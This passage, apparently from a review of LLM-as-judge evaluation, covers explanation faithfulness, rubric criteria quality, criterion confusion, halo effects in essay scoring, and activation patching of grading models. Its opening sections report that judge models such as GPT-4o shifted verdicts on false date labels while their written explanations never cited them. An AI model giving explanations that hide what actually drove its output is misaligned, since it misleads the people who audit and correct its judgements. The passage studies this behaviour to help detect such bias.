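A written explanation is even less reliable as a record of what produced a verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses the term "rationalization bias" for persuasive explanations that cite features that did not cause the verdict.

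Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this by attaching false labels to pairs of answers. For example, they dated one answer to 1950 and the other to 2025. They then swapped the labels and measured how much the judge's choices shifted. Six judges each compared 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories.

On the factual answers, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards the "newer" answer, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. On the stories, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its explanations of factual verdicts, but its choices still shifted by 32 points.

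Explanations can also include factors that had little effect on the choice. The writers' supposed ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's explanations on the factual set, although swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points.

The judges had to state their choice before explaining it. Judges that reason first might do better, and all six models are now old. But this format is common, and anyone who relied on these explanations to find bias would have missed most of it.

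### Are the criteria and weights reasonable?

Li and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the criteria that the four judge models had written. Three people rated each set of criteria from 1 to 5, using 50 items from each test set.

| Quality rated | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.95 | 4.89 | 4.70 | 4.89 |
| Clarity | 4.93 | 4.90 | 4.78 | 4.87 |
| Comprehensiveness | 4.80 | 4.84 | 4.64 | 4.71 |

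These ratings show that the criteria looked sensible, but the standard was low. The instructions gave "level of humor" as an example of an irrelevant criterion for solving an equation, and almost any serious criterion seems relevant by comparison. The crowdworkers also did not compare the criteria with expert-written ones. On RubricBench, such a comparison showed that models had missed many requirements people considered essential.

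The ratings are also a poor guide to how well a model will judge. People rated Mistral's criteria almost as highly as GPT-4's, but Mistral did far worse on LLMBar.

Li and colleagues had crowdworkers weight the criteria by dividing 100% among them. They converted people's and models' weights into rankings and compared the rankings using a version of Kendall's distance. The basic distance counts the pairs of criteria that two rankings put in opposite orders. Suppose one person ranks accuracy first, then helpfulness, relevance and detail, while a model swaps helpfulness and relevance. Four criteria make six pairs, and the rankings disagree on one, so the distance is 1 out of 6. A larger distance means the rankings are less similar, unlike Kendall correlation, which increases with similarity. The study used the top-*k* version of the distance, which can also compare lists that do not contain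 all the same items.

The models' rankings were usually further from people's than two people's rankings were from each other. The paper names four exceptions among the 16 combinations of model and test set: on FairEval, GPT-3.5, and on InstruSum, every model except GPT-4. On average, GPT-3.5's rankings were closest to people's and Mistral's were furthest.

Comparing weights by rank is crude because it ignores their size. In the earlier example about explaining vaccines to a child, answer A wins with weights of 50% for accuracy, 30% for simplicity and 20% for length. Weights of 41%, 39% and 20% put the criteria in the same order, so the distance is zero, but answer B wins by 7.77 to 7.42. Conversely, swapping weights of 26% and 25% counts as a disagreement but will rarely change a verdict.

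The study therefore gives some reason to check a model's weights, but not to call them wrong. People also disagreed with one another, so a gap between a model's ranking and one person's may reflect a different but defensible priority.

### Does each score measure what its name says?

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict must change when a small edit changes the quality being judged, and must stay the same when an edit does not affect that quality. The same conditions can be used to test a score on one criterion.

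In an earlier study, *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran nearly this test. They took 1,000 good texts, damaged each in 18 ways, and had GPT-3.5 score every version on 11 criteria. Human annotators checked a sample to confirm which criteria each kind of damage should affect. The table shows how far the average score fell for four kinds of damage.

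| Damage | Targeted criterion | A criterion that should not change |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that contradict the source | Non-contradiction, 3.68 | Fluency, 2.80 |
| Spelling mistakes | Grammar, 3.65 | Simplicity, 1.30 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | Coherence, 0.15 | Grammar, 0.17 |
| A missing sentence | Informativeness, 0.11 | Simplicity, 0.01 |

GPT-3.5 failed both conditions. It lowered its fluency score for fluent writing that contained a factual contradiction, and its coherence score hardly changed when the sentences were shuffled. GPT-4 was better at lowering the score for the criterion being tested but worse at keeping the other scores unchanged. Telling the models to consider only the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently.

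The numbers on a scale can also influence a score. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels without changing their descriptions, then converted the scores back to the original numbering. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted scores never matched the originals better than repeated runs with the normal numbering matched each other. They usually matched less well, and every judge was affected to some degree.

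### The halo effect in essay marking

When a fault in one quality lowers the scores for others, the cause may be a halo effect. Psychologists have documented this effect in human raters since at least 1920, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gives it as a reason to judge criteria in separate calls. The effect is difficult to measure because good writers tend to be good at several things, so correlated scores may be correct.

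Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate the two in an audit published in August. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses before collecting data, then had 12 language models mark 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national exam on five competencies. A statistical model predicted each score:

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \alpha - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

The left side compares the probability of a score $k$ with the probability of the next lower score. On the right, $\theta$ is the essay's overall quality, $\alpha$ is the judge's severity, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the competency, $\rho$ allows for differences between repeated runs, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of reaching score $k$.

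The difference between the actual and predicted score is the residual. If a judge scores an essay higher than predicted on grammar, argument and vocabulary, an overall impression may have raised all three scores. Sunkavalli measured this halo effect as the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different competencies.

The judges' average halo was 0.264. Sunkavalli compared this with an average of 0.148 for trained people who had marked two sets of English essays, known as sets 7 and 8. The gap of 0.116 just exceeded the registered threshold of 0.10, so the models appeared to show more halo than people. But the models and people marked different essays, in different languages and on different criteria. The people's halo also differed widely between the two sets, at 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7 and 0.26 on set 8.

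Sunkavalli then had 11 of the language models mark the same English essays on the same criteria as the people, fitted one statistical model to all the scores for each set, and found the opposite result.

| Essays | Models' halo, range | Models' median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model had more halo than the higher of the two human raters. The human raters' halo figures had also risen sharply, although their marks had not changed.

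This is probably because a residual depends on which other raters are in the calculation. Suppose people and models are equally severe on average, and two people give an essay 5 on every criterion while 11 models give it 3. If the calculation includes only the people, the predicted score is about 5 and their residuals are near zero. If it includes everyone, the prediction falls to about 3.3, so both people appear to have marked every criterion too high, and their shared opinion of the essay looks like halo.

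The joint calculation may therefore favour the models, which outnumbered the people by 11 to 2. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and discloses that the check came after the first result was known, in response to a reviewer's criticism. The audit gives no credible evidence that models have more halo than trained people, but it does not establish that they have less.

Comparing each model with itself avoids having to match models to people. When six of the cheaper models scored each competency of 125 Portuguese essays in a separate call, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases in five of the six. This supports DnA-Eval's use of separate calls. But lower correlation does not prove that the scores became more accurate, because adding random noise to each score would lower it too. Separate calls also cannot remove the whole problem, since GPT-3.5 confused criteria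 in Hu and colleagues' study even though each prompt asked about only one.

### What correlated scores do to an audit trail

Five criterion scores look like five pieces of evidence, but they are worth fewer if they share errors. If the errors in $k$ equally weighted scores have a correlation of $r$, averaging the scores reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent scores:

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

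If Sunkavalli's halo figures measure shared error, five scores from one call are equivalent to about 2.2 independent scores, and five from separate calls to about 3.0. In Feuer and colleagues' experiment, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. Some of that correlation may be real, because strong models tend to write answers that are better in several ways, but it leaves little evidence that the judges could tell the criteria apart.

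Correlated scores can also mislead a developer about what is wrong with a text, even when the verdict is right and was calculated correctly from the scores. Suppose a judge finds a false claim in a summary and lowers its fluency score as a result, and the summary loses because of that score. A developer who trusted the scores would work on the writing style and leave the false claim in place.

In Sunkavalli's audit, every model's marks correlated similarly with the human marks (0.47 to 0.56), but the harshest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points out of 1,000. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points, so an audit trail should record the exact model version. Having the old and new versions mark the same 20 essays would usually have revealed four of the five version changes in the study. Detecting the smallest change, a shift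 of 19 points, required about 100 essays.

### Inside two trained judges

In *Beyond Scores* (September 2026), Vasava and Jiang looked for the steps between an error in a text and the resulting score. They studied Themis and Prometheus, two open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, both trained to grade text. They used GPT-4o to insert one error into each of a set of news summaries. Four kinds of error affected readability: a wrong preposition, a wrong tense, a misspelling or a change of order. The other four affected the facts: a wrong name, a wrong number or date, a confused reference or a reversed meaning.

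The main technique, activation patching, replaces part of the model's internal activity on the damaged summary with its activity on the original. The effect is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{damaged}}}{X_{\text{original}} - X_{\text{damaged}}}$$

where $X$ is a measure of the model's output, such as its expected rating. If the original gets a 4, the damaged version gets a 3 and the patched run gets a 3.6, the effect is 0.6. That part of the model therefore carries much of the information that lowered the rating.

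Both models process text through 32 layers in sequence. In the first few layers, the effect was strongest at the altered word. Layers up to about the 15th compared that word with other text and passed the result to the position where the rating appears. Later layers turned it into a number, which became readable around layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. The same pattern appeared in a second collection of news summaries. Llama-3-8B, the general model that was trained to become Themis, already had much of this structure.

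The findings give some support to the idea that scores respond to particular faults. The ratings depended on the altered words, and the models processed different kinds of error differently. The effect of a wrong preposition spread to neighbouring words, while the effect of a wrong name stayed at the name. Themis also gave a 2 for wrong names and reversed meanings but a 4 for a wrong tense, which is a sensible order of severity.

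However, the experiment covered only errors that moved the judges' expected rating by at least 0.05 on the five-point scale. Vasava and Jiang dropped the rest, which left only 25–40% of the readability errors and 50–70% of the factual ones. The result shows how these judges reach a lower rating when an error affects it, but not that errors usually have this effect.

The study did not test written explanations, because the prompts told both models to output only a digit. It also did not test whether a fault in one quality lowers the score for another. It does suggest caution about judges that write scores and a verdict in one call, because information about an error can travel directly from the text to the final rating. A model could therefore produce a verdict without relying on the criterion scores it has written. A calculator that receives only the scores prevents this.

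### What a person can do with a per-criterion record

A per-criterion record can be useful even if it does not describe what happened inside the model. A person can correct a wrong entry or change the weights, then recalculate the verdict without running the judge again. A written rationale does not provide a rule for updating the verdict when one of its reasons is false.

Developers can also count the entries, because each question has the same place in every record. With SESSE, a developer can see which small votes decided a comparison, and with DeCE, a legal company can compare precision and recall across jurisdictions. If people have labelled the correct answer for each line of a checklist, developers can calculate how often the judge wrongly passes or wrongly fails that line. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting both rates because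 they show which lines to rewrite.

The records can show how two judges differ even when there are no correct answers to compare them with. In *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on 600 judgements about research reports, and in 452 of them Gemini marked the criterion as met and Sonnet did not. A person can check those 452 judgements against the reports to see whether Gemini was too lenient or Sonnet too strict.
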